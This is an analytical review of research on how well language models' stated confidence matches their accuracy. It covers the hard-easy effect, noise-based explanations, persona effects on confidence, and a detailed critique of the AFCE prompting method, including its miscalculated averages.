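The averages hide large differences between models. The last column below shows how many points overconfidence rises for each one-point rise in difficulty. It is close to 0 if confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and close to 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty.

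| Model | True probability | Confidence | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
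| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

Apart from the smaller Llama, the models guessed about equally well, close to the ceiling of 56.8%, but their confidence differed far more. Haiku's confidence stayed near 80% whatever the margin. In Moore and Healy's study, students' estimates rose by 0.88 points for each point of actual score, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.12. The reasoning models' average of 0.17 is much closer to that figure than the chat models' 0.73, though the students' quizzes were a very different task.

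Some of the best results may reflect memorized life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every reply for signs of specific table values, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of replies from R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% from o3. The hard-easy effect remained among replies with no such evidence, but each of these three models had 45 or fewer of them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because it had 692 such replies, and its coefficient was still 0.18.

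### Weaker models and rarer programming languages

If the Dunning-Kruger effect applies to language models, less competent models should overestimate themselves more. *Do Large Language Models Show Human-like Biases?* (Singh, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this question, tested chatbots such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on 40 questions and found that a resemblance to the effect was "not conclusively evident".

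*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tested six models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with up to 1,000 questions per language. The weaker models were the most overconfident. A given model was also more overconfident in rarely used languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways. Absolute confidence was a score between 0 and 1 that the model gave with its answer. For relative confidence, the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers used a rating system like those used for chess players to turn these choices into a score for each question, then rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1.

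Relative confidence can rank questions but can't show overconfidence, because the rescaling puts a model's average confidence somewhere in the middle of the range however accurate the model is. Subtracting accuracy from that average tends to make weak models look overconfident and strong ones underconfident, which is the pattern the study reports.

The study's correlations are not conclusive either. The study defines overestimation as absolute minus relative confidence, and this measure rises with actual performance (a correlation of 0.775), the reverse of the headline claim. The figures for models are also identical to those for languages, including the p-values, even though there were six models and 37 languages. With six models, a correlation of that size would not be statistically significant. The gaps between absolute confidence and accuracy are therefore better evidence, and they show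 at least that confidence did not fall as far as accuracy did.

### How noise produces the same patterns

Psychologists had already disputed whether such patterns in people reveal a bias at all. People seemed underconfident in research that grouped judgments by the true probability of an event, but overconfident in research that grouped them by stated probability. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found both patterns in the same data. They could reproduce both by assuming that people form a true judgment and that random error then alters the number they report.

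In an invented example, a model answers 100 hard questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each, and 100 easy ones, with a 90% chance. It reports the correct figure for four out of five questions, chosen at random, and the other figure for the rest.

| | Stated 60% | Stated 90% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 80 answers, 48 right | 20 answers, 12 right | 66% | 60% |
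| Easy questions | 20 answers, 18 right | 80 answers, 72 right | 84% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 84% | | |

Across all 200 answers, the model's confidence and accuracy both average 75%. When the answers are grouped by difficulty, the model is overconfident by 6 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 6 on the easy ones, which is a hard-easy effect. When they are grouped by stated confidence, it is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%. The model is therefore underconfident on the easy questions but overconfident at 90%, even though these two groups contain mostly the same answers.

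Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe two further sources of the hard-easy effect. The first is the limited range of the confidence scale. On two-choice questions with confidence between 50% and 100%, someone who gets everything right cannot be overconfident, and someone who gets half right cannot be underconfident. The second is luck. A student with a 75% chance on every question, and 75% confidence, looks overconfident if she gets six out of ten right and underconfident if she gets nine. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both in studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions, the effect almost disappeared.

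Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears across a series of tests. It does so whenever

(correlation between confidence and accuracy) × (spread of confidence) < (spread of accuracy)

where the spreads are standard deviations across tests. A person who ignores the questions and clicks at random meets this condition, because the correlation is zero. So, in almost all realistic cases, does a person with perfect calibration on every question, because luck adds to the spread of accuracy. Merkle concluded that the effect cannot support one explanation of confidence over another.

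The same reasoning applies to the Dunning-Kruger effect. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) accounts for it without assuming that unskilled people are worse at judging themselves. A person who has bad luck on a test looks both less skilled and more overconfident. *Skill and self-knowledge* removed this effect of luck by measuring people's skill on a separate set of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated their own scores more, but differences in self-insight contributed almost nothing to the pattern.

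Random error does not explain all human overconfidence, however. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a way to calculate how much apparent overconfidence it would produce in a perfectly calibrated person, and participants in their study showed clearly more than that.

### Telling a shared bias from shared noise

Luck can't explain the LifeEval results, because the life tables give the exact probability of success. Luck also has little effect on results from sets of a thousand or more questions. Michael and colleagues also didn't use the models' own scores to decide which LifeEval questions were hard.

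The remaining possible explanation is error in the confidence scores themselves. To test for random error, researchers could ask each question many times, with slightly different wording, and average the replies. If averaging shrank the hard-easy effect, noise in individual replies would be part of the cause. This test is easier with models than with people, because a model can answer each time without remembering its earlier answers. Michael and colleagues took one answer per question, with randomness switched off for every model except o3, so they could not measure this noise. The code study collected repeated samples and used ten rewordings of the prompt, but it treated each as a separate participant instead of averaging them.

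The LifeEval averages suggest that something pushes confidence upwards as well as making it less responsive to difficulty. If errors only pulled every score towards the middle of the scale, by enough to reproduce the observed rise of 46 points, confidence would be about 27% at the narrowest margin and 74% at the widest. The actual figures were about seven points higher at both ends. Most of this upward push came from the chat models. The reasoning models showed a hard-easy effect but no general overconfidence, with an average confidence of 53.5% against an average true probability of 54.2%.

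Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, provide more direct evidence about variation between replies. They drew ten replies per question from three small reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 50%. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the squared gap between confidence and correctness. This improved calibration but not discrimination. Throughout training, the model gave few different confidence scores to the same question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower. A model that repeats the same few high numbers will show the hard-easy effect with very little random noise.

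Wang and colleagues also explain why training has trouble correcting this. The model learns only from replies it produces, and the adjustment to each confidence score is proportional to how often the model already gives that score. If a model gives "95%" in 99 replies out of 100, it rarely produces a lower score that training could reward. This cause of unresponsive confidence comes from the training method, and nothing in the human studies suggests that people share it.

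To show that people and models share a bias, researchers would have to give both the same questions, estimate the noise in each group's ratings and compare the remaining errors. None of these studies did so. Michael and colleagues and the code study had no human participants. Cash and colleagues tested both people and ChatGPT, and found that they were overconfident about many of the same drawings. But drawings that are hard for both would produce this overlap even if people and ChatGPT had different reasons for not lowering their confidence enough.

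### Newer models

Models can be underconfident even on very hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models and one human volunteer 200 four-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these 50, the best-calibrated models and the volunteer were somewhat underconfident. The models tended to say 25%, the level of a blind guess, but were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unanswerable questions.

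These questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable, which may be why confidence fell so far. Similarly, models taking a graduate economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of easier tasks barely tracked their own success.

More reasoning does not reliably make models' stated confidence more accurate. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's average squared error in confidence was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident.

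Models' stated confidence is still poorly calibrated on some ordinary reasoning tasks. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared trivia with mathematics and logic puzzles. When GPT-5.4 rated its answers afterwards, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 on trivia, 0.32 on mathematics and 0.29 on logic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.47. ECE does not show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports this for questions that models answered as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

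The hardest questions so far are unsolved problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of settling each, which had to be at least 50%. After removing 13 that were already solved or badly formulated, they compared the forecasts with the results of about three weeks of attempts. The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine of the 87 problems (10.3%). The forecasts still helped somewhat to distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't (AUROC 0.714). It solved three of the eight problems it rated in the eighties, but only two of the 42 it rated in the fifties.

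Noise in the model's estimates could explain much of this gap, because the model used those estimates to choose the problems. Suppose it considered 1,000 conjectures and could solve 20 of them. If it gave a rating above 50% to half of those 20, and by mistake to 8% of the other 980, it would list 88 problems and solve ten of them. These figures are invented, but they come close to the real result. The model would have judged more than 90% of the conjectures correctly, but its forecasts would still be far too high because they would not reflect how rarely an open problem can be solved.

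## How role-play changes a model's confidence

Developers often tell a language model to play a role, such as a patient teacher or an expert in tax law. The role gives the model no new facts, so one might expect its accuracy and confidence to stay about the same. Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in the first half of 2024. They gave the models science questions at high-school, college and expert level, in sets of ten. One prompt had the model answer the questions in a role, and another had it estimate a score out of ten without answering, as in AFCE.

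### Experts, laypeople and strangers

The first experiment used three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman and a "randomly chosen person". All three models gave higher estimates for the expert than for themselves, and lower estimates for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also rated the randomly chosen person below themselves, while Claude's estimates were fairly balanced. Accuracy stayed much the same whichever role the model played. At least for GPT-4o, the expert effect must come mainly from the harder sets, because with no role it already estimated its score on high-school biology at 99.4%, which left almost no room for a higher estimate as an expert.

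In the prompts in their appendix, Xu and colleagues told the model that it was the expert or the layman when it had to answer the questions. When it had to estimate the score, they told it that someone called A was an expert in, say, physics, and asked how many questions A could answer. The estimate was therefore about somebody else, so the prompts don't support their conclusion that models can easily be manipulated into inflated confidence with expert personas.

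The main text describes the procedure differently, saying that the model adopts a persona and then estimates its own confidence. But the abstract of *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper that also proposes AFCE, matches the appendix. It describes a comparison of models' self-assessment with their assessment of experts and laymen.

If the appendix is right, the result is unsurprising, because physicists do better than laypeople on physics questions and a model that predicts this is using relevant information. The experiment doesn't show that a model becomes more confident in its own answers when it is told it is an expert.

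### A score with the sign reversed

Xu and colleagues summarised this experiment with an "overplacement score":

(estimate for the other person − accuracy in that role) − (estimate for itself − its own accuracy)

They took the idea of overplacement from Moore and Healy, whose formula is

(estimate for oneself − estimate for the other person) − (own score − other person's score)

Xu and colleagues' formula puts self and other in the opposite order from Moore and Healy's, so a positive score in one is a negative score in the other. Xu and colleagues' "overplacement" towards experts means that the models rated experts too highly relative to themselves, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. Likewise, "underplacement" towards laymen is overplacement in Moore and Healy's sense.

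Changing the sign would not fix the score, because the two formulas also use different data. Moore and Healy compared each student's estimate with another student's actual score. Xu and colleagues had no real experts or laypeople, so they used the model's accuracy when it played an expert or a layperson.

Suppose a model gets six out of ten questions right in any role, but estimates that it will get seven and that an expert will get nine. Xu and colleagues' score is (9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 2, which treats the estimate for the expert as three points too high. But if real experts get nine, that estimate is correct, and Moore and Healy's formula gives (7 − 9) − (6 − 9) = 1. The model has overplaced itself by one point, because it estimates that it is two points behind the experts when it is three behind.

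When accuracy is the same in every role, the accuracy terms in Xu and colleagues' score cancel out, leaving the estimate for the other person minus the estimate for the model itself. This difference shows how the model ranks itself against experts and laypeople, but not whether the ranking is wrong.

The score also doesn't test the human pattern, in which students overestimated how well they had done relative to others after easy quizzes and underestimated it after hard ones. That would require comparing such estimates on easy and hard questions, with real scores for the other people. Xu and colleagues' conclusions are about differences between roles.

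### Gender, race and age

The second experiment did put the model in a role for both prompts. Each prompt began by telling the model that it was, for example, a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 54, and then asked how many questions "you" could answer correctly. Four races, three genders and four age groups give 48 possible combinations. For each group, Xu and colleagues subtracted accuracy from estimated score, so a negative number means underconfidence. Their main findings were:

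| | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Underconfident in every group | Underconfident in every group | Fairly balanced |
| Gender | Lowest for women | Lowest for women | Nearly uniform |
| Race | Lowest for Asian people | Lowest for White and Asian people | Small differences |
| Age | Lower for 18–24 and 55+ | Lower for 18–24 and 55+ | Very small differences |

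Accuracy varied little between groups, so nearly all the variation came from the estimates. GPT-4o varied least, which means the effect is not common to all models.

Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about race. They write in the introduction that an Asian persona is more confident than personas of other races, but report in the results and conclusion that it is less confident. In the conclusion, they also single out Asian, female and older personas as underconfident, although their results show that Llama and Claude are underconfident in every group, and that Claude's estimates are low for White people as well.

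They suggest that models are less confident in roles that the training text associates with poor performance. A common American stereotype is that Asian students get high marks in science, so on this explanation the Asian persona should have been more confident. If the results section is correct, Llama's confidence estimates were lower for that persona. A stereotype about modesty could explain that, but if the explanation can fit either result, neither result is much evidence for it.

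The word "underconfident" has the same problem as the overplacement score. A typical 60-year-old would probably get fewer college physics questions right than Claude does. If Claude lowers its estimate when told it is 60, it may be giving a sensible forecast for such a person. The estimate counts as underconfident only because it is compared with Claude's own answers.

Xu and colleagues report results for four more models in their appendix. They write that Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B had larger gaps between confidence and accuracy in all demographic categories, and take this as a sign of greater bias. But demographic bias would appear as gaps that differ between groups. A model that is equally overconfident in every role is badly calibrated without treating any group differently.

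### How far accuracy stays the same

There is good evidence that a model's accuracy hardly changes when it plays a less able person. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 750 reading questions that Norwegian primary-school pupils had answered. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student might not always be right. The pupils got 69% right, while the models got between 96% and 98.5%, and the more capable models tended to be the least realistic. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

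*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also states that models struggle to "unknow" what a character would not know. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) introduces the term "competence leakage" for cases where simulated learners show knowledge or reasoning they are not supposed to have.

Expert roles are different because they can make a model less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, the source of Xu and colleagues' high-school and college questions. Every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy, and the shortest lowered it least. Xu and colleagues' roles were only a few words long, which may be why accuracy changed so little in their study. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 38 expert roles and 1,140 open-ended questions. The roles made answers sound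 more expert and professional but changed their overall quality only slightly.

Roles can also harm other kinds of accuracy more. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found that personas lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models they tested. This metric measures whether a reply meets the user's requirements, so a model could do worse on it without getting more facts wrong.

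Descriptions of other people can affect factual accuracy too. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that irrelevant descriptions of the person asking could make models lose up to 55% of their original accuracy on a set of biomedical questions. *Calibrated?* (2026) added mentions of sexual orientation or religion to medical questions, and accuracy fell significantly in most models. Confidence also fell, but not enough to keep the models calibrated. The study measured confidence by how much repeated answers agreed in meaning, rather than by asking the models for a number. Because such a score is computed from the answers, it has some reason to change when they do, while a stated number need not change.

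### Instructions and social cues

Evidence is mixed on whether an instruction simpler than a role can change a model's stated confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) began prompts with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" and found little difference in confidence, accuracy, calibration or discrimination.

*SteerConf* (2025) takes a more direct approach and tells the model how confident to be. Its strongest instructions, which *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces, tell the model to give either low or high confidence on almost all answers. GPT-3.5's scores mostly moved as instructed. Milder wording was less reliable, and on one set of ethics questions an instruction meant to raise confidence lowered it by 1.79 points. A model that lowers its scores when told to is following an instruction, so the change reveals little about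 how it judges itself.

Social cues are a better test because they contain no request for a particular score. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed short remarks before the questions. Some remarks were approving, some critical, and some irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The researchers tested three small models on eight tasks, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column below shows how closely stated confidence followed token-probability confidence.

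| Remark before the questions | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tone of a prompt can inflate confidence. But irrelevant remarks raised confidence slightly more than criticism did, so most of the effect seems to come from adding any text to the prompt. Only the extra 0.15 of a point from approval needs a social explanation. The comparison also does not show whether the remarks changed accuracy.

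*Label Over Logic?* found that labels naming the source of an online comment did not significantly change three newer models' confidence in their judgments of the comment.

Changing the supposed author of an answer can have a larger effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) presented a model's own answer as if the user had written it, then asked for a confidence score. This reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%. The experiment compares self and other more cleanly than the one with experts and laymen, because only the answer's apparent author changes.

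### Biased self-assessment or faithful imitation

The demographic results have two possible explanations. The role may distort the model's assessment of its own ability, so that Claude underrates its ability in physics when told that it is a woman. Or the model may give a number that fits the character, while its assessment of itself is unchanged.

Imitation could change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. A model can predict that a child would fail half of a test and still be unable to miss the same questions the child would. It would then state confidence that fits the child's ability but answer with its own. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't rule out imitation, although a model that fully imitated a layman would also make a layman's mistakes.

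Xu and colleagues take the same result as a sign that models use separate processes for answering and for estimating confidence. This doesn't follow either, because the two prompts were for different tasks, and the role could affect the response to only one of them even if a single process produced both.

Imitation also fits some of the human evidence. Sun and colleagues found a gender gap in confidence among their human participants, but none in accuracy. A model that gives lower confidence estimates when playing a woman, while answering equally well, shows a similar gap. Whether that gap is the right size is unknown, because Xu and colleagues did not give their questions to people from the groups they named. Their results therefore can't distinguish an accurate portrayal of a group from a stereotype.

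Some of the differences may come from the change in the prompt's wording rather than from bias or imitation. If a remark about a toaster can raise confidence, any other change in wording might too. A useful control would be to add descriptions that carry no information about ability, such as the day of the week the person was born. Differences between races or age groups would mean more if they were clearly larger than the differences between these descriptions.

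Imitation better explains the general drop in Llama's and Claude's estimates, because most people would do worse than these models on such questions. The smaller differences between groups could have any of the three causes.

Researchers could distinguish between the two main interpretations by asking a model in a role to estimate how many questions the character would get right and how many of the answers it is about to give will be correct. If only the first estimate changes with the role, the model is imitating the character, but if both change, the role has affected the model's self-assessment. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a related check for models told to give false or persuasive answers. The researchers show the finished answer to the same model in a new conversation, without the original instruction, and ask for its confidence again.

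Both readings lead to the same problem for someone deciding which answers to check, because a score that depends on the role no longer describes the answers. AFCE separates the confidence estimate from the answer, but it did not prevent this problem because both prompts included the role. A developer who wants a model to play a character can leave the role out of the prompt that asks for confidence.

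## Asking for confidence before any answer is given

Xu and colleagues first tested AFCE in its original form, with no role in the confidence prompt, against five other ways of obtaining a confidence score on the same three models. They chose AFCE for the role-play experiments because it gave the best calibration.

### Two prompts for ten questions

The procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter puts ten multiple-choice questions in one prompt and asks how many the model can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. The model replies with a number and no explanation.
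2. In a separate prompt, the model receives the same ten questions and replies with ten option letters.
3. The experimenter divides both results by ten. If the model estimated 8 and got 6 right, its confidence is 80% and its accuracy 60%.
4. After repeating this for many sets of ten, the experimenter groups the sets by confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE).

The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels, making nine subtasks. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert-level questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who have a PhD or are working towards one. The level is only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-4o got 95% right in college biology but 73% in high-school physics.

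Xu and colleagues compared AFCE with these baselines:

- The ordinary prompt asks for an answer and a confidence score in the same reply.
- The top-k prompt asks for the model's several best guesses, with a probability for each.
- Sampling-based confidence uses three replies per question.
- Token-probability confidence appears only in the results for Llama.
- The quiz prompt asks the model to answer ten questions and estimate how many it got right.

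The quiz prompt is the fairest control. It also produces a score out of ten, but the model gives it after answering, in the same reply. The other four baselines produce a score for each question.

### Results by difficulty

The table shows the average ECE, in percentage points, across the three subjects at each level, calculated from the individual results that Xu and colleagues published.

| | Ordinary | Top-k | Sampling | Quiz | AFCE |
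|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high school | 12.0 | 11.1 | 18.3 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o, college | 20.1 | 21.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o, expert | 37.3 | 32.9 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3, high school | 24.7 | 15.9 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3, college | 25.7 | 14.1 | 33.0 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| Claude 3, expert | 49.1 | 18.8 | 56.5 | 50.2 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, high school | 17.1 | 11.4 | 23.7 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
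| Llama-3-70B, college | 21.4 | 15.6 | 27.8 | 19.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, expert | 42.5 | 24.7 | 51.7 | 38.6 | 16.8 |

AFCE had the lowest error for all three models in every expert subject. It also had lower error than the quiz prompt in every expert subject for the four other models in the appendix, so it did better than the quiz prompt in all 21 comparisons. This is the best evidence for the method, because such a consistent result across seven models is unlikely to come from a chance selection of questions.

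Xu and colleagues also published average confidence for GPT-4o. On the three expert subjects, it was 73% with the quiz prompt and 61% with AFCE, while accuracy was 46% and 48%. Most of the improvement therefore came from lower confidence. In expert biology, however, confidence fell by 7 points and accuracy happened to be 7 points higher, so only half of the improvement came from lower confidence.

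On the six high-school and college subjects, GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% to 90%. AFCE may therefore make the model more responsive to difficulty, or the model may just recognise the style of GPQA questions. GPT-4o's quiz scores were similar in college chemistry (58%) and expert biology (59%), so comparing these subjects helps to separate the two explanations. AFCE lowered its confidence by 4 points in chemistry and 7 in biology, but this difference is too small to show which explanation is right.

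In a straight-line fit to GPT-4o's nine results, confidence rose by about 0.51 points for each point of accuracy with the quiz prompt and by about 0.78 with AFCE. The corresponding figure for Moore and Healy's students was 0.88. But Xu and colleagues could not obtain the students' questions, so GPT-4o answered different ones. The students also made their estimates after answering. The quiz prompt matches their procedure more closely than AFCE does, but its slope is much further from theirs.

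### Averages printed under the wrong model

The headline result for GPT-4o is wrong. Xu and colleagues write that AFCE reduced the model's average ECE by 58.4% compared with the ordinary prompt, but the nine published results average 23.2 with the ordinary prompt and 13.2 with AFCE, a fall of 43%.

The averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to be swapped. The nine Claude results average 33.2 and 13.8, the figures printed for GPT-4o, and the averages for every other method fit the same swap. Both the preprint and the conference version contain the error.

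| Compared with | GPT-4o average as printed | Recalculated average | Fall with AFCE as published | Recalculated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 33.2 | 23.2 | 58.4% | 43% |
| Top-k | 16.3 | 21.7 | 15.3% | 39% |
| Sampling | 40.4 | 29.0 | 65.8% | 54% |
| Quiz | 38.7 | 17.9 | 63.8% | 26% |

The correction matters most for the quiz prompt, where the benefit shrinks from nearly two thirds to about a quarter. AFCE still has the lowest average for all three models.

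One of Llama's averages is also wrong, and the error understates AFCE's advantage. The printed average for token probability is 15.1, barely above AFCE's 14.5, but the nine results average 16.7. AFCE's gain is small either way, and token probabilities provide a score for every question without a second prompt.

### How an uninformative score could do as well

A lower ECE doesn't show that a model's confidence is better matched to the questions. If Llama-3-70B had reported 56% confidence every time, whatever the question, its average gap from the accuracies in the AFCE test would have been 14.5 points, the same as its average ECE with AFCE. The best fixed score would have given a gap of about 15.3 points for Claude and 15.9 for GPT-4o, compared with ECEs of 13.8 and 13.2 with AFCE. Nobody could choose these fixed scores without already knowing the models' accuracy. Even so, only GPT-4o beats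 its fixed score by more than two points.

Llama-3.2-90B, one of the models in the appendix, came close to giving a fixed confidence score. With AFCE, its average confidence was exactly 80.0% in seven of the nine subjects, although its accuracy in those seven ranged from 33% to 95%. Its ECE was 5 points in high-school chemistry, where it got 75% right, and 46.7 in expert chemistry, where it got 33% right. The ECE was low in high-school chemistry because the model's accuracy there happened to be close to its usual score of 80%.

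Lowering confidence can also make calibration worse on easy questions. In college biology, Llama-3-70B got 90% right with both the ordinary prompt and AFCE, but its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 with AFCE. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 10 of those 17.1 points, so at least 7 must come from underconfidence. Claude's ECE in the same subject rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AFCE may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

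*Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, the workshop version of the study, describes small models as overconfident regardless of difficulty, and larger models as overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In the later appendix, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral 8x7B were likewise overconfident in all nine subjects with AFCE.

Mixtral's results also show that the quiz prompt can be an unfair control. In high-school biology, Mixtral got 25% right with the quiz prompt and 82% with AFCE. Its confidence was also higher with AFCE, at 90% compared with 83%, so AFCE improved its calibration because the model answered better when it only had to answer.

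### Sets, single questions and small samples

AFCE produces one score for each set of ten answers, so it has no AUROC for single answers. Xu and colleagues did not report how well the scores ranked the sets. The method can help with decisions about a whole set, such as whether to send a batch of questions to a stronger model.

Scoring whole sets also makes the ECE hard to compare with that of most baselines. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half of its questions and 50% on the other half, but gets 70% right in each half. Its ECE is 20 points when scored question by question. But its average confidence over a mixed set of ten is 70%, so an estimate of seven out of ten would be nearly perfect. Errors within a set can cancel like this for AFCE and the quiz prompt, but not for the other methods.

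The number of sets is also small. An appendix lists 220 expert questions in physics, 210 in chemistry and 100 in biology, but the published accuracies are consistent with totals of 180, 180 and 70. At ten questions per prompt, the expert results come from 18, 18 and 7 estimates. Claude's most impressive result, an ECE of 2.0 in college physics, comes from ten estimates.

Luck alone produces some error in samples of this size. If a model had a 60% chance of answering each of the 70 biology questions correctly and estimated six out of ten every time, its ECE would still average about 5 points. This average would be higher if the estimates varied, since each group would contain fewer questions. GPT-4o's ECE of 10.0 in expert biology is therefore not far from what a well-calibrated model might get.

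Xu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o test with the questions in random order and with sets of five, and report no substantial differences. Random order changed little, but with sets of five, GPT-4o's average ECE over the nine subjects rose from 13.2 to 17.2 for AFCE and from 17.9 to 23.5 for the quiz prompt. AFCE still had the lower error. Some of the added error came from higher confidence. In college physics, for example, confidence rose from 88% to 96% while accuracy fell slightly. A score that depends on how many questions are in the prompt may not apply to a single question.

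### Open-ended questions

Multiple-choice options might help a model judge its chances, so Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two sets of 100 questions without options. All three methods were well calibrated on the questions from NaturalQuestions. Accuracy was 74% with each, and ECE was 6 for the ordinary and quiz prompts and 4 for AFCE.

The difference was much larger on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions. With the quiz prompt, GPT-4o got 36% right and its average confidence was 78%, so its ECE was 42. With AFCE it also got 36% right, but its average confidence was 25%. The published ECE for AFCE is 6, which is impossible because opposite errors don't cancel in the ECE, so it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here.

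One of the three numbers must be wrong. An accuracy of 31%, the figure for the ordinary prompt, would fit an ECE of 6. In either case, AFCE brought confidence much closer to accuracy, turning strong overconfidence into mild underconfidence. But the test used only 100 questions, in ten sets of ten, and Xu and colleagues tested no other model this way.

### Whether answering crowds out self-assessment

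Xu and colleagues suggest that producing factual answers takes up so much of a model's processing that the model defaults to a typical confidence score. They write that separating the two tasks lets the model focus fully on estimating its confidence. They add that skipping the answer may prevent "overthinking", and they leave the mechanism to future work.

The experiment gives this explanation little support. In the AFCE test, the model answered with ten letters and no written reasoning, and GPT-4o's accuracy was about the same with the quiz prompt, so there was little visible thinking to crowd anything out. Claude's top-k results also fit the explanation poorly. The top-k prompt asks for several guesses and confidence together, yet Claude's average ECE was 16.3, close to AFCE's 13.8 and far below the quiz prompt's 38.7.

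The activations of small models provide more direct support. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared a prompt that asks only for confidence, which is in effect AFCE for a single question, with one that asks for an answer and confidence together. They treated a model's activations as a point in a space with many dimensions. They subtracted the average point for low-confidence replies from the average for high-confidence replies to get a "confidence direction". To get an "accuracy direction", they subtracted the average for questions the model usually gets wrong from the average for questions it usually gets right.

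Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When the model rated its confidence without answering, the similarity reached +0.26. When it answered and rated its confidence at once, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which means that whatever raised its stated confidence tended to go with lower accuracy.

These figures come from different layers of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The result shows that answering can disturb the link between confidence and accuracy in a small model, but not that this caused the overconfidence of GPT-4o or Claude.

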